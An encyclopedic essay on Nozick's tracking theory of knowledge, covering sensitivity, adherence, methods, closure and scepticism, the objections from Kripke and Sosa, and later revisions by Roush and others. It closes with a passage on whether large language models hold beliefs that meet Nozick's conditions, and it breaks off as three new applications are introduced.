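# Nozick's tracking theory of knowledge and whether AI systems know or track truth

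## Nozick's four conditions for knowledge

The tracking theory of knowledge, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) set out in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), distinguishes knowing something from merely being right about it. On this theory, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and, had things been somewhat different, she would still have believed it if it were true and would not have believed it if it were false. Nozick called this relation between belief and fact tracking. The knower need not be able to justify the belief, so one can also ask whether a dog or a language model tracks a fact, provided one can say what it believes.

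Twentieth-century discussions of knowledge usually began from the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows that p (where p is any statement) if p is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. The justification requirement is meant to exclude luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. If it does, she was right but did not know that it would. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which a person has a justified true belief and still does not seem to know. In both, the person infers something true from something false that he had good grounds to believe. The same encyclopedia entry quotes a similar case from about 770, by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty people see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there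 under a rock.

In the version that Nozick (1988) uses in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of his 1981 chapter, he is in an office with two other people. He has a lot of evidence that the first owns a Ford, so he believes that someone in the office owns a Ford. The first person no longer has one, but the second, a stranger to Nozick, does. Nozick's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know that someone in the office owns a Ford.

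### Sensitivity and adherence

One way to deal with such cases is to require that the fact cause the belief. Nozick rejects this requirement because it suits mathematical and ethical knowledge badly and counts some beliefs as knowledge when they are not. Suppose a person is floating in a tank, oblivious to his surroundings, and scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank while someone stimulates his brain. His being in the tank is part of what causes the belief, but he does not know that he is there.

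Nozick's alternative is the sensitivity condition: if p were false, S (the subject) would not believe that p. This is a subjunctive conditional, a statement of what would be the case if something else were the case. To judge a conditional such as "if the bridge had been shut this morning, Anna would have taken the ferry", we imagine the same morning with the bridge shut, change only what the closure requires, and ask whether Anna takes the ferry. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed this way of judging conditionals into a theory. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the less it differs from the actual world, the closer it is. The conditional is true if Anna takes the ferry in the closest world where the bridge is shut (or in all of the closest ones, if several tie). What she does in more distant worlds, such as one where the ferries have also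 sunk, does not affect whether the conditional is true.

The sensitivity condition is much weaker than a demand that error be impossible. Nozick uses possible worlds as an illustration, without committing to any theory of them. He also says very little about what makes one world closer than another, as Baumann notes in *Nozick's defense of closure*. This omission matters whenever a verdict depends on a disputed case.

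The Ford case is undisputed. In the closest world where nobody in the office owns a Ford, the stranger has no Ford or is somewhere else. Nozick's evidence about the first person is unchanged, so he still believes that someone in the office owns one. He would hold this belief even if it were false, so it fails the condition.

Whether someone knows something can depend on their surroundings. Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn in good light, and believes that it is a barn. Normally he would know. But suppose that, without his knowing it, the region is full of papier-mâché copies that look exactly like barns from the road. Most people would then no longer say that he knows, even though he is looking at a real barn and nothing about him or the barn has changed. Nozick takes the example from Gail Stine, who credited it to Carl Ginet. She had used it to discuss the view that to know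 something is to be able to rule out the relevant alternatives to it. It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant, and Stine found it unclear whether copies count if they once stood in the district but are gone now. Nozick's condition implies that an alternative is relevant if it would or might be the case were p false. If copies stand all around, the object might have been a copy if it had not been a barn, and Henry would have taken it for a barn. If the copies are all in another country, the object would have been something else, perhaps a haystack, and he would not have been fooled. Nozick remarks that, with this criterion, talk of relevant alternatives is only a longer way of stating his condition.

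The man in the tank meets the third condition, however. If he were not in the tank, nobody would be putting the belief into his head, and he would not believe that he was in one. But the operators could have given him any other belief instead, including the belief that he was not in a tank. His belief is sensitive to p's being false but not to p's being true. Nozick therefore adds a fourth condition, adherence: if p were true, S would believe that p.

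That gives four conditions. S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p. In symbols: not-p □→ not-(S believes that p).
4. If p were true, S would believe that p. In symbols: p □→ S believes that p.

The box and arrow stand for the subjunctive "if … then". A true belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 tracks the truth. In 1981, Nozick called condition 3 variation and condition 4 adherence, and he called a belief sensitive when it met both. Later writers use "sensitivity" for condition 3 alone, as Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity*.

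On the standard theory of conditionals, the closest world in which p is true is the actual one, so conditions 1 and 2 (p is true and S believes it) would guarantee condition 4, the adherence condition. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (Adams, Barker and Clarke, 2017) makes this point. To avoid this redundancy, Nozick requires S to believe p in the actual world and also "for some distance out" among the nearby worlds where p is true. He gives the example of a photon that was emitted and went to the left. It is a further claim that the photon would go to the left if emitted. He was not sure that this explanation would help, and he told readers to rely on their own understanding of the subjunctive if it did not.

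On the wider reading, the man in the tank fails the adherence condition, because there is a world very like his own in which he is in the tank but the operators do not give him the belief. A newspaper reader also fails it in a case that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a country's dictator, and the first editions report it. Later all the papers and broadcasters falsely deny the story, and everyone who encounters a denial believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man misses every denial and goes on believing the truth. He would have given up the belief if he had heard what everybody else heard, so he does not meet the condition that if the dictator had been killed, he would believe it. Nozick concludes that he does not know. This verdict is less secure than the one about the Ford, because the man read a correct report, and one could reasonably say that he knew and was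 lucky to keep his knowledge. Adams and colleagues, who defend their own tracking theory, treat adherence as a valuable feature of some kinds of knowledge but do not require it of all.

Much of Nozick's account had been in print for a decade, as he acknowledges in a long note, and friends who read a draft pointed some of the earlier work out to him. Alvin Goldman proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967 and an account using subjunctive conditionals in 1976. Fred Dretske argued in 1971 that S knows p on the strength of certain reasons only if S would not have those reasons unless p were true. In the same year, L. S. Carrier used subjunctive conditions that included the sensitivity condition itself. David Armstrong's 1973 theory required a lawlike link between the belief and the fact believed. "Clearly, the idea is one whose time has come," Nozick wrote. In the chapter *Epistemology* of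 his book on Nozick, A. R. Lacey reports that reviewers generally thought the account of knowledge the best part of *Philosophical Explanations*, but adds that it is not very original. Nozick did observe that Dretske had no equivalent of the adherence condition.

### Holding the method fixed

The four conditions as they stand give the wrong answer in the case of a grandmother whose grandson visits her. She sees that he is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her that he was fine, to spare her the upset, and she would believe them. Her belief that he is well therefore fails the sensitivity condition, because she would hold it even if it were false. But she is looking at him, so it would be absurd to deny that she knows he is well.

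What has gone wrong is that the imagined situation swaps one way of forming the belief for another. She actually relies on her eyes; in the situation where he is ill she would rely on her relatives. Nozick's remedy, on page 179 of the 1981 book, is to build the method into the definition. S knows that p by way of method M if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p by way of M.
3. If p were false, and S used M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p by way of M.
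4. If p were true, and S used M to settle whether p, S would come to believe p by way of M.

The test of the grandmother's belief is therefore what she would believe if her grandson were unwell and she saw him and spoke to him. She would notice that he was unwell, so her belief meets the sensitivity condition. The kind lies her family would have told her are irrelevant.

Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017), in *Methods Matter*, count three versions of the theory in Nozick's book: a simple one, one with a single method, and one for beliefs based on more than one method. Nozick's example for the third is a father who believes his son is innocent of a crime, both because the court has seen conclusive proof and because he has faith in his son. Only the proof tracks the truth. Whether the father knows depends on which method would determine his belief if the two conflicted. He does not know if he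 would have believed his son innocent whatever the court had heard.

Nozick counts two methods as the same if they are the same in experience, or "from the inside". Becker and Black add that a person need not be aware of what method he is using, and they report that critics have found it strange to combine this internal criterion with a theory that otherwise depends on the connection between belief and world. If the grandmother's method were "seeing one's grandson with working eyes", no one in a tank could use it, and the sensitivity condition would have nothing to test there. Under Nozick's rule, the person in the tank, whose experience is just like hers, is using her method and getting a false result.

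Mathematics needs separate treatment because truths such as 7 + 5 = 12 are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. There is no possible world in which they are false, and on the standard theory a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Anyone who believes a necessary truth therefore meets the sensitivity condition, even by a lucky guess. Nozick's solution, on pages 186–87 of *Philosophical Explanations*, is to rely on the adherence condition. Adams and colleagues give the example of a boy called Bobby, who believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because his grandmother told him, though she was guessing. She might easily have guessed 13, and Bobby, still taking her word, would then not have believed that 7 + 5 = 12. He therefore fails adherence and does not know. A child who can add would still have reached 12 in that situation.

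This works only if condition 4 covers possible worlds other than the actual one, and Adams and colleagues doubt that the conditionals Nozick used entitle him to that. They would rather change the logic of the conditionals. According to Becker and Black, Sherrilyn Roush, another defender of tracking, concluded instead that a sensitivity analysis cannot be given for knowledge of logical truths at all.

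### The sceptic and closure

Nozick developed the account for a purpose outside the theory of knowledge and noticed only afterwards what it implied about scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing of what they think they know. He wanted to explain how knowledge is possible, not to refute the sceptic. His explanation grants the sceptic that it is logically possible to be dreaming, or to be floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while electrodes supply every experience.

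The sceptic can use the tank in two ways. The simpler is to argue that ordinary beliefs fail the sensitivity condition. I could be in the tank, believing that I am reading a book when I am not, so the sceptic concludes that it is false that if I were not reading, I would not believe I was. Nozick replies that the conditional concerns only what would or might happen if I were not reading, not every possible situation. If I were not reading, I would be making lunch or out for a walk, not in a tank, so the tank does not count against my belief.

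The stronger form of the argument starts from the question of whether I know that I am not in the tank. Nozick agrees with the sceptic that I do not. If I were in the tank, everything would seem just as it does now, and I would still believe that I was not in it, so my belief fails the sensitivity condition. He counts this result in favour of his theory, because he thinks that anyone who considers the matter honestly will admit that there is no way to tell.

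From there it looks like a short step to the conclusion that I know almost nothing. Nozick lays out the step with an example from his own situation at the time of writing:

- p: I am in Jerusalem, awake, on a chair.
- q: I am not in a tank on Alpha Centauri where someone stimulates my brain to make me believe that p.

When someone knows that p entails q, the sceptic argues that he would know q if he knew p, that he does not know q, and that he therefore does not know p. This argument relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows p and competently infers q from it thereby knows q.

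Nozick tests the two statements separately. If p were false, he would be standing up, or lying down asleep, or in some neighbouring town, and he would not believe in any of those situations that he was awake on a chair in Jerusalem, so he tracks p. If q were false, he would be in the tank and would still believe that he was not, so he does not track q. He therefore knows p, knows that p entails q, and can draw the inference, yet he does not know q. This means that closure is false, and the sceptic cannot infer that he does not know p from the fact that he does not know q.

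This happens because the sensitivity conditions for p and q can concern different possible worlds. When p entails q, p is false in every world where q is false, but p may also be false in worlds where q is true. The worlds where q is false may be a small and remote part of the worlds where p is false. The sensitivity condition for p concerns only the closest worlds where p is false, and these may be far from the worlds relevant to q. Nozick gives the example of being born in a particular city, which entails being born on Earth. Imagining that you were born in a different city is very different from imagining that you were born off the planet, and there is no reason why your beliefs should be the same in both cases.

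Nozick then argues that closure should be expected to fail in any theory that requires belief to vary with the truth of what is believed, as he thinks knowledge does. To describe that variation, a condition has to say something about what the person believes in some situations where p is false. But a valid inference from p to q preserves truth, and a condition that is always preserved along with it will most likely be about situations where p and q are both true. Such a condition doesn't describe any variation. The argument is conclusive for theories that include condition 3. For other theories it is a strong suggestion, and Nozick presents it as one, saying "most likely" and admitting that he has no general description of the conditions that do carry over.

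The sceptic argues that I do not know I am outside the tank because I would believe the same thing if I were inside. This assumes that knowledge requires belief to vary with the truth. To conclude that I am also ignorant of everything else, he relies on closure, which holds only if knowledge requires no such variation. Nozick says the sceptic "cannot be right both times". Tracking also explains why David Hume found that his sceptical conclusions disappeared when he dined and played backgammon with his friends. Hume tracked the friends and the backgammon, and he could recover his doubt only by turning his attention to the one fact he did not track.

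Nozick accepts that people can gain knowledge by inference. As Baumann points out, someone who knows that she is sitting on a chair can come to know by inference that she is not climbing the wall, because if she were climbing it, she would not believe that she wasn't. According to Baumann, Nozick accepts that knowledge passes between statements that one knows to be equivalent, from a particular case to "there is something of this kind", from p to "p or q", and from p and q taken separately to "p and q". Nozick denies that it always passes from a general statement to its instances, or from "p and q" to q alone.

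The last of these consequences is the hardest to accept. On Nozick's theory, I can know that I am seated and not a brain in a vat that falsely thinks itself seated, because the closest way for the whole claim to be false is for me to be standing, and then I would not believe it. But I do not know, on its own, that I am not such a brain in a vat. Nozick accepted this consequence. Jonathan Wolff reports in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) that many critics think it reduces the theory to absurdity.

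## Objections from Kripke and Sosa, and attempts to repair the theory

Nozick could present the failure of closure as something we must accept to answer the sceptic. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that closure also fails on Nozick's theory in ordinary cases, where there is no sceptic to answer and this defence does not apply. He gave the argument in a lecture at the American Philosophical Association in the early 1980s, and it circulated as a manuscript until he published it as *Nozick on Knowledge* (2011). Adams (2005) recalls in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* that the lecture was so crowded that he and Dretske could not get into the room.

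### The red barn and the choice of method

Kripke's best-known example changes the countryside full of fake barns so that the fakes come in every colour except red, because nobody can fake a red barn. Peg looks at a real red barn in good light. She believes that there is a red barn in front of her, and that there is a barn. If there were no red barn, she would see a fake of another colour or an empty field, and would not believe that she saw a red barn, so that belief meets the sensitivity condition. But if there were no barn, there might be a white fake in its place, and she would take it for a barn. So on Nozick's theory Peg knows that there is a red barn but does not know that there is a barn.

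Nozick had already accepted that someone can know "p and q" without knowing q, and a determined defender can accept it here too. This is much harder to accept about barns, because many people are somewhat inclined to say that nobody can tell whether he is in a tank, but nobody is inclined to say the same sort of thing about Peg. The problem also arises without fakes. Baumann cites a case from Risto Hilpinen in which a thermometer that is reliable between 0°C and 100°C shows 37°C. The person reading it knows that it is 37°C, but her belief that it is not below −40°C fails the sensitivity condition, because at such temperatures the thermometer might show anything.

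Adams and Clarke, in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, reply that Kripke overlooks the method. Peg forms both beliefs from the look of a red barn. If she had seen a white fake, she would have wrongly believed that there was a barn, but she would have formed that belief from a different look, and so by a different method. That mistake therefore does not count against her. They compare her with Pam, who thinks that Saabs are luxury Volkswagens. Pam is wrong about many cars, but she never mistakes anything else for a Beetle. When she recognises a Beetle by its shape and size, she seems to know that it is a Volkswagen. Adams and Clarke also answer the worry that a "red-barn method" is contrived by pointing out that sticklebacks detect rivals in the mating season by a red spot.

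The reply works only if we read Nozick's definition as requiring that, if there were no barn, Peg would not believe *from the look of a red barn* that there was one. This reading puts the method in the consequent of the conditional. If it were in the antecedent, we would have to suppose that there is no barn and that Peg nevertheless uses the red-barn method. Then, as Baumann notes, she must be seeing the wrong colour or be badly confused, and she could easily go wrong. Putting the method in the consequent brings the condition close to Dretske's 1971 test of whether she would have had her evidence if the belief had been false.

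Even then, Nozick gives no rule for how finely to describe a method. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, shows how much this matters by returning to the grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If her method is looking at him, her belief doesn't track the truth, because if he were ill he might be sitting with a book, and she would think he was well and enjoying it. If her method is watching him run around, her belief fails again, because if he were ill he might run sluggishly, and she would think he was just putting on weight. The method could be narrowed further to watching him zip about at full speed. If he were ill and she used that same method, he would still be zipping about, and she would still believe he was well. A method described that narrowly includes all her evidence, so her evidence has to be the same whether he is well or ill.

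Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Baumann thinks it probably has no solution. Defenders can describe Peg's method so that she knows there is a barn, and critics can describe it so that she does not. Without an argument for one description, the reply is as plausible as the objection, which Baumann calls an impasse. The impasse is worse for the defender than for the critic, because the theory was supposed to explain why Peg knows, and it cannot do that if we choose her method by first deciding that she knows.

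### The dictator and the sloppy scientist

Kripke's next case uses the adherence condition and Harman's newspaper reader. On Nozick's theory, this man does not know that the dictator is dead (p), because he believes it only as a result of missing the denials. Kripke adds a second statement (q), that the man has read an uncontradicted report of the death. In every nearby situation where p and q are both true, he has read the report and no denial, so he believes both. If "p and q" were false, either the dictator would be alive and the papers would have reported nothing, or the man would have seen a denial and lost his belief. He therefore meets both conditions for "p and q", and the theory implies that he knows "p and q" but does not know p.

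Adams and Clarke answer that he knows neither. The newspaper belongs to a totalitarian state. If the man is savvy, he rejects much of what it prints, so he might well not have believed "p and q" even though it was true, and he fails the adherence condition. If he is gullible, he believes the paper's falsehoods too and fails the sensitivity condition. The argument about the gullible reader is weak, because the sensitivity condition concerns the closest situations in which "p and q" is false, and he goes wrong there only if the paper would have announced the death of a living dictator. A regime that hides deaths has no obvious reason to invent one. A defender of the tracking theory does better to give up adherence as a general requirement, as some later tracking theorists have done. In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey wants to keep a role for sensitivity but sees compelling reason to drop adherence.

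The third case concerns justification. Steve, a sloppy scientist, gives a drug to patients in several trials. They recover, and he concludes that the drug cures the disease. He is right, but he forgot to run a placebo control group. A placebo would in fact have done nothing, so if the drug did not work, the patients would have stayed ill and Steve would not have believed that it worked. He tracks the truth, but Kripke holds that he does not know it, because his confidence was not justified.

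Adams and Clarke accept that Steve knows that the drug works. They argue that he would have failed Nozick's conditions if he had been careless in giving the drug and recording the results, but he only neglected to check the results independently. He has the information that the drug works but lacks confirmation that he has it, much as a truthful witness is already reliable before cross-examination shows the jury that he is.

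How convincing this is depends on whether knowledge needs justification at all. Adams thinks it doesn't, because his dog Raven knows that a squirrel ran up the tree even though she has no means of checking her eyesight. Barrington describes a case that is harder for Adams. A doctor offers a patient a choice of two tests and warns him that there is overwhelming evidence against one of them. The patient picks that one, it comes back positive, and he believes the result. The test is extremely accurate, and the evidence against it was a long run of coincidences. The patient tracks his disease, but only by ignoring everything he has heard about the test. Raven isn't ignoring any evidence, so one can say that she knows and the patient doesn't. Barrington admits that a reader who shares Nozick's view of evidence may not be persuaded.

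### Predictions

Kripke's barn and dictator objections concern closure. In *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore*, Sosa (1999) attacked the sensitivity condition itself. A man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building and a little later believes that it is in the basement. Surely he knows this. But if the bag were not in the basement, it would probably have snagged on the way down without his noticing, and he would still believe that it had arrived.

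Jonathan Vogel had already argued in 1987 that the sensitivity condition rules out knowledge by induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In one of his later examples, sixty golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole, and a spectator believes that they will not all get a hole-in-one. If they were all about to get one, he would still believe this, since he would have no evidence beforehand that they would. People would likewise still hold most of their beliefs about the future, or about things out of sight, if those beliefs were false.

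Defenders have two main answers. Kelly Becker accepts that the man does not know that the bag is in the basement, but says that he does know it is very probably there, and that we confuse the two because they are so close. This saves the condition, but it means that most everyday claims to know what will happen are strictly false. Kevin Wallbridge argued in 2018 that the belief is sensitive after all. When we imagine the bag not being in the basement, he says, we should go further back and imagine that the man never dropped it, rather than imagine a near-miraculous snag. If he had never dropped it, he would not believe that it had arrived.

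Philosophers call a conditional "backtracking" if judging it means changing the past in this way. Barrington argues that Nozick needs such conditionals. Someone who sees lightning nearby knows that she is about to hear thunder, but her belief is sensitive only if there would have been no lightning had there been no thunder coming. Sometimes, though, the smallest change is not in the past. In Barrington's example, an official orders a nuclear strike that destroys a country, and concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. The only way to survive, which nobody knows about, is to be covered in tin foil at the moment of impact, standing on one's head with a mouth full of tomato juice and humming the birthday song. A world in which Frank happens to be doing this differs from ours much less than a world in which the country is still standing. So in the closest world where Frank is alive,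 the official still thinks he is dead, and on Nozick's theory the official does not know that Frank is dead. This closest way of being wrong is also absurdly improbable, and whether the official knows seems to depend on the improbability rather than the closeness.

### The belief that one is not mistaken

Sosa's other objection concerns beliefs about one's own beliefs. In an example from Vogel, a woman asks her honest friend Omar whether his shiny shoes are new, and he says that he bought them yesterday. She knows that the shoes are new. She also believes that she is not mistaken about this, and it would be strange if she did not know that too. But if she were mistaken, she would still believe that the shoes were new. Anyone who reflects on something she believes also believes that she is not mistaken about it, so the woman would still believe that she was not mistaken. It seems, then, that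 a belief of this kind can never be sensitive, however good the evidence.

Salerno, in *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, replies that Sosa and Vogel misread the belief that one is not mistaken. They take "I am not mistaken about p" to mean "it is not the case that I believe p and p is false", which would be true of someone who had never thought about Omar's shoes. People who say it normally mean "I believe p, and p is true", which is false whenever p is false. If Omar's shoes had been old, he would have said so, and she would not have believed that they were new or that she was right to think so. Her belief that she is right can therefore track the truth.

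Salerno may well be right about what people mean, but a person can still believe the weaker statement, which follows from the stronger one. On his account, the woman knows that she believes truly that the shoes are new, but does not know that she doesn't believe it falsely. Topey rejects replies of this kind because they treat two nearly identical beliefs so differently. He suggests that the weaker belief is not accidental, because she holds it on the same grounds as her belief about the shoes, which does respond to the facts.

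### Safety

Sosa thought Nozick was right to look for a connection between belief and fact across possible situations, but had stated it the wrong way round. He proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, the condition that if S believed p, p would be true.

This looks like the sensitivity condition (if p were false, S would not believe p) turned around, in the way that "if it is a dog, it is an animal" becomes "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog". Subjunctive conditionals, on the theory of Stalnaker and Lewis, cannot be turned around like this. To test sensitivity we go to the closest worlds where p is false, however far away they are. To test safety we stay among the nearby worlds where S believes p and check whether p is true in them. (Like Nozick with adherence, Sosa needs more worlds than the actual one, or every true belief would be safe.)

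Williamson, in *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, gives one example of safety without sensitivity and one of the reverse. An ordinary person's belief that she is not a handless brain in a vat is safe, because she is not one in any nearby world, but it is not sensitive. For "I am the Pope", the sensitivity conditional is true, because if Williamson were not the Pope, he would not believe that he was. But the safety conditional is false, because in the closest world where he does believe it, he is deluded.

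By replacing sensitivity with safety, Sosa can give the philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to the sceptic, that he knows he has hands and knows he is not deceived about it. The man at the chute also knows where his bag is, provided that no nearby world contains a snag. Sosa has to assume this, and it isn't obvious, since a snag would be a very small change from the actual world. Topey objects more generally that if p is true in every nearby world, any belief in p is safe, even one unconnected with the facts. On the safety account, we know that we are not brains in vats because the worlds where we are brains in vats are far away, and our beliefs don't have to track whether we are in one.

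Safety does not guarantee closure either. In an example of Williamson's, someone is good at recognising poodles but mistakes wolves for dogs, and there are many wolves nearby. Her belief that there is a poodle in front of her is safe, but her belief that there is a dog is not, because she could easily have formed it on seeing a wolf. The example has the same structure as the red barn case, and Baumann finds it remarkable that philosophers generally don't treat closure as a serious problem for safety. One reason may be that safety is easier to repair. If we count only the worlds in which she infers "dog" from "poodle", she holds both beliefs in exactly the same worlds, so the dog belief is safe if the poodle belief is. The same restriction does not help sensitivity, because the nearest worlds where someone has no hands still differ from the nearest worlds where she is a handless brain in a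 vat.

All of this assumes the standard theory of conditionals, which Williamson rejects. In his view, "if A were true, C would be true" means that C is true in every contextually relevant possibility in which A is true. Both conditions then range over the same fixed set of possibilities, so they are equivalent and the apparent failures of closure are illusions. If he is right, Nozick's answer to the sceptic fails, because it depends on those failures being real.

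### Roush's probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush kept sensitivity and adherence but gave up two of Nozick's assumptions: that possible worlds are the way to state them, and that every piece of knowledge must meet them. She set out her theory in *Tracking Truth* (2005) and revised it in *Sensitivity and Closure* (2012). Where Nozick has subjunctive conditionals, she has conditional probabilities. S tracks p if she truly believes it and:

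- P(S does not believe p | p is false) > s
- P(S believes p | p is true) > t

The vertical bar means "given that". The thresholds s and t are above 0.5 and depend on how much false positives and false negatives matter to whoever is judging whether S knows.

Every way p could be false now counts in proportion to its probability, so there is no need to rank worlds by similarity. Roush illustrates the advantage with a person looking at a tree. It is physically possible for a strange cosmic ray to vaporise the tree and then sit in its place, looking exactly like it. A world where this happens is more like ours than one where landscapers dug up the tree and drove it away, but it is so improbable that it hardly affects the first formula.

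Roush's other change is a clause for inference. In the 2005 version, S knows p if she tracks p, or if she knows some other statements, knows that they imply p, and believes p on that basis. Peg tracks the fact that there is a red barn, so she can know by inference that there is a barn. The man in the dictator story can infer p from "p and q", and the woman can infer from the newness of Omar's shoes that she is not mistaken about them. To know that q implies p, S must be disposed to manage the two beliefs together, meaning that P(S does not believe q | S does not believe p) and P(S believes p | S believes q) must both be high. This requirement replaces the sensitivity condition for logical truths, which cannot be false. Roush thinks the theory needs no repair for the sloppy scientist, because she does not require justification for knowledge.

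Roush later saw that errors accumulate under the 2005 clause. Each inference can add a little error, and since an inferred belief counts as known, one can keep inferring from it until the sensitivity of the last belief is no better than a coin toss. In 2012 she therefore required S to *track* the premises, not merely know them. She also made explicit that the conclusion must rest on the premise, meaning that P(S does not believe p | S does not believe q) is above a threshold z. She argued that the conclusion of a one-step inference from a single premise has a sensitivity of at least s × z. With s and z both at 0.95, this minimum is about 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two, and 0.81 after three.

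The revision also has a problem. In a district with many white fakes, Peg would often believe that there was a barn without believing that there was a red one. Although this time she did infer that there was a barn from her belief that there was a red one, her belief fails the new requirement, so Kripke's objection applies again.

Roush's calculation also depends on the assumption that a person who seldom goes wrong when the premise is false will also seldom go wrong when the conclusion is false. This assumption can fail, because the conclusion may be false only in the situations that fool the person. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations in which Omar's shoes are not new, and the woman wrongly believes they are new in 50 of them. The sensitivity of that belief is 0.95. Her belief that she is not mistaken is false in exactly those 50 situations, and she holds it in all of them,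 so its sensitivity is zero. Roush has since referred readers to a 2017 paper in which she stated an "important condition" on the result.

She answers the sceptic separately, arguing that having a hand does not imply that one is not a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat could have a hand.

She offers no such clause for induction. An inductive argument needs many premises, and each adds potential error. With thirty premises and thresholds of 0.95, her formula guarantees a sensitivity of only about 0.2. She also wants to deny that a driver knows his fuel gauge is reliable if he reached that conclusion by reading it many times and assuming each time that the tank held what the gauge showed. The sensitivity condition explains this case well, because he would still conclude that the gauge was reliable if it were not.

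Without such a clause, the man at the chute has to track the bag directly. Roush's rules hold fixed whatever affects p more than p affects it, which seems to include his having dropped the bag. If he dropped it and it is not in the basement, it snagged without his knowing. Roush says that the owner of a parked car that a thief might have taken knows only that it has probably not been stolen, because that is what he tracks. By the same reasoning, the man at the chute knows only that his rubbish is probably in the basement.

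## Whether a language model's correct answers meet the conditions

Nozick's second condition requires the subject to believe that p, so something without beliefs cannot track anything. A large language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Its makers train it on a large body of writing and usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program believes anything.

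### Whether there is a belief to test

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a "bare-bones" model, the trained program with nothing added, has no beliefs. When asked which country lies south of Rwanda, it produces "Burundi" because that word is likely to come next in human writing. Knowing that a word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about Africa, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about twinkling. A model contains knowledge in the same sense as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia knows things. Shanahan's main reason is that only something that can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world can have beliefs about the world, and a model alone has nothing to check its words against. He is less dismissive of a larger system that regularly consults outside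 sources, though he advises caution there too.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but people still get many things right as a by-product. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does so, and set four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence makes no difference and a model that believes a sentence disbelieves its negation. It should work the same way for every subject, and the model should use it to decide what to output.

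This reply defeats the argument from word prediction, but it does not meet Shanahan's demand that a believer be able to respond to new evidence. One reason not to require this ability for belief is that the sensitivity condition largely tests whether a belief responds to how things are, so the requirement would put part of the definition of knowledge into the definition of belief. Another is that people can hold beliefs that no evidence would change.

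Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, take a stricter view than Shanahan. They hold that crediting a model with knowledge is a category mistake, because belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states. They consider only the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Nozick's theory does not require justification, so their objection that models lack it does not apply. Their denial that models have beliefs would matter, but it rests on a definition of belief that excludes machines from the start.

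Other researchers have tried to measure how firmly models hold what they seem to believe. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to sort statements into those that the model believes, disbelieves or leaves open. They then estimated how probable the model takes a believed statement P to be, given some other statement x that it does not disbelieve. The stability of P is the proportion of these other statements that leave P above the threshold for belief:

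stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of statements x)

A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable. In twelve models, the median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. In 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more than equally probable but more stable ones when someone challenged them in conversation. This link between the internal states and the model's later output is some evidence that the states resemble beliefs. It is not evidence of tracking, since a false belief can be as stable as a true one.

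*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attempt to apply theories of knowledge to language models, left out tracking. It turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests and surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% thought that the language models of the time did not know anything and 11% thought that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether a language model could know something in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

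In Fierro and colleagues' strictest test, a model knows something only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. By that test, it did not know that platypuses are mammals, although it did on two of the looser definitions. Few people would pass the strict test for anything they believe. Nozick's theory has no such requirement. He rejects closure, so a mistake about eggs would not by itself prevent the model from knowing that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick, but they attribute to him the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which his theory was meant to replace. They also describe Gettier as having challenged Nozick's definition, though Gettier's paper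 came out eighteen years before *Philosophical Explanations*. Their tests do not measure tracking, because none of their five definitions contains a subjunctive condition.

### Three ways for the fact to be different

Suppose that a model believes what it consistently answers. The sensitivity condition is then that the model would not give the answer if the answer were false. This condition can be read in three ways for a program that learns from text up to a certain date and then stays in use for months. The fact might have been different before training, in which case the training text would have been different too. It might have changed after training, too late to affect the text. Or the world might stay the same and only the prompt, the text or picture that a user gives the model, might change. Hardly anyone has applied Nozick's definition to such cases, and the three examples that follow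 are new applications of it, not published findings.

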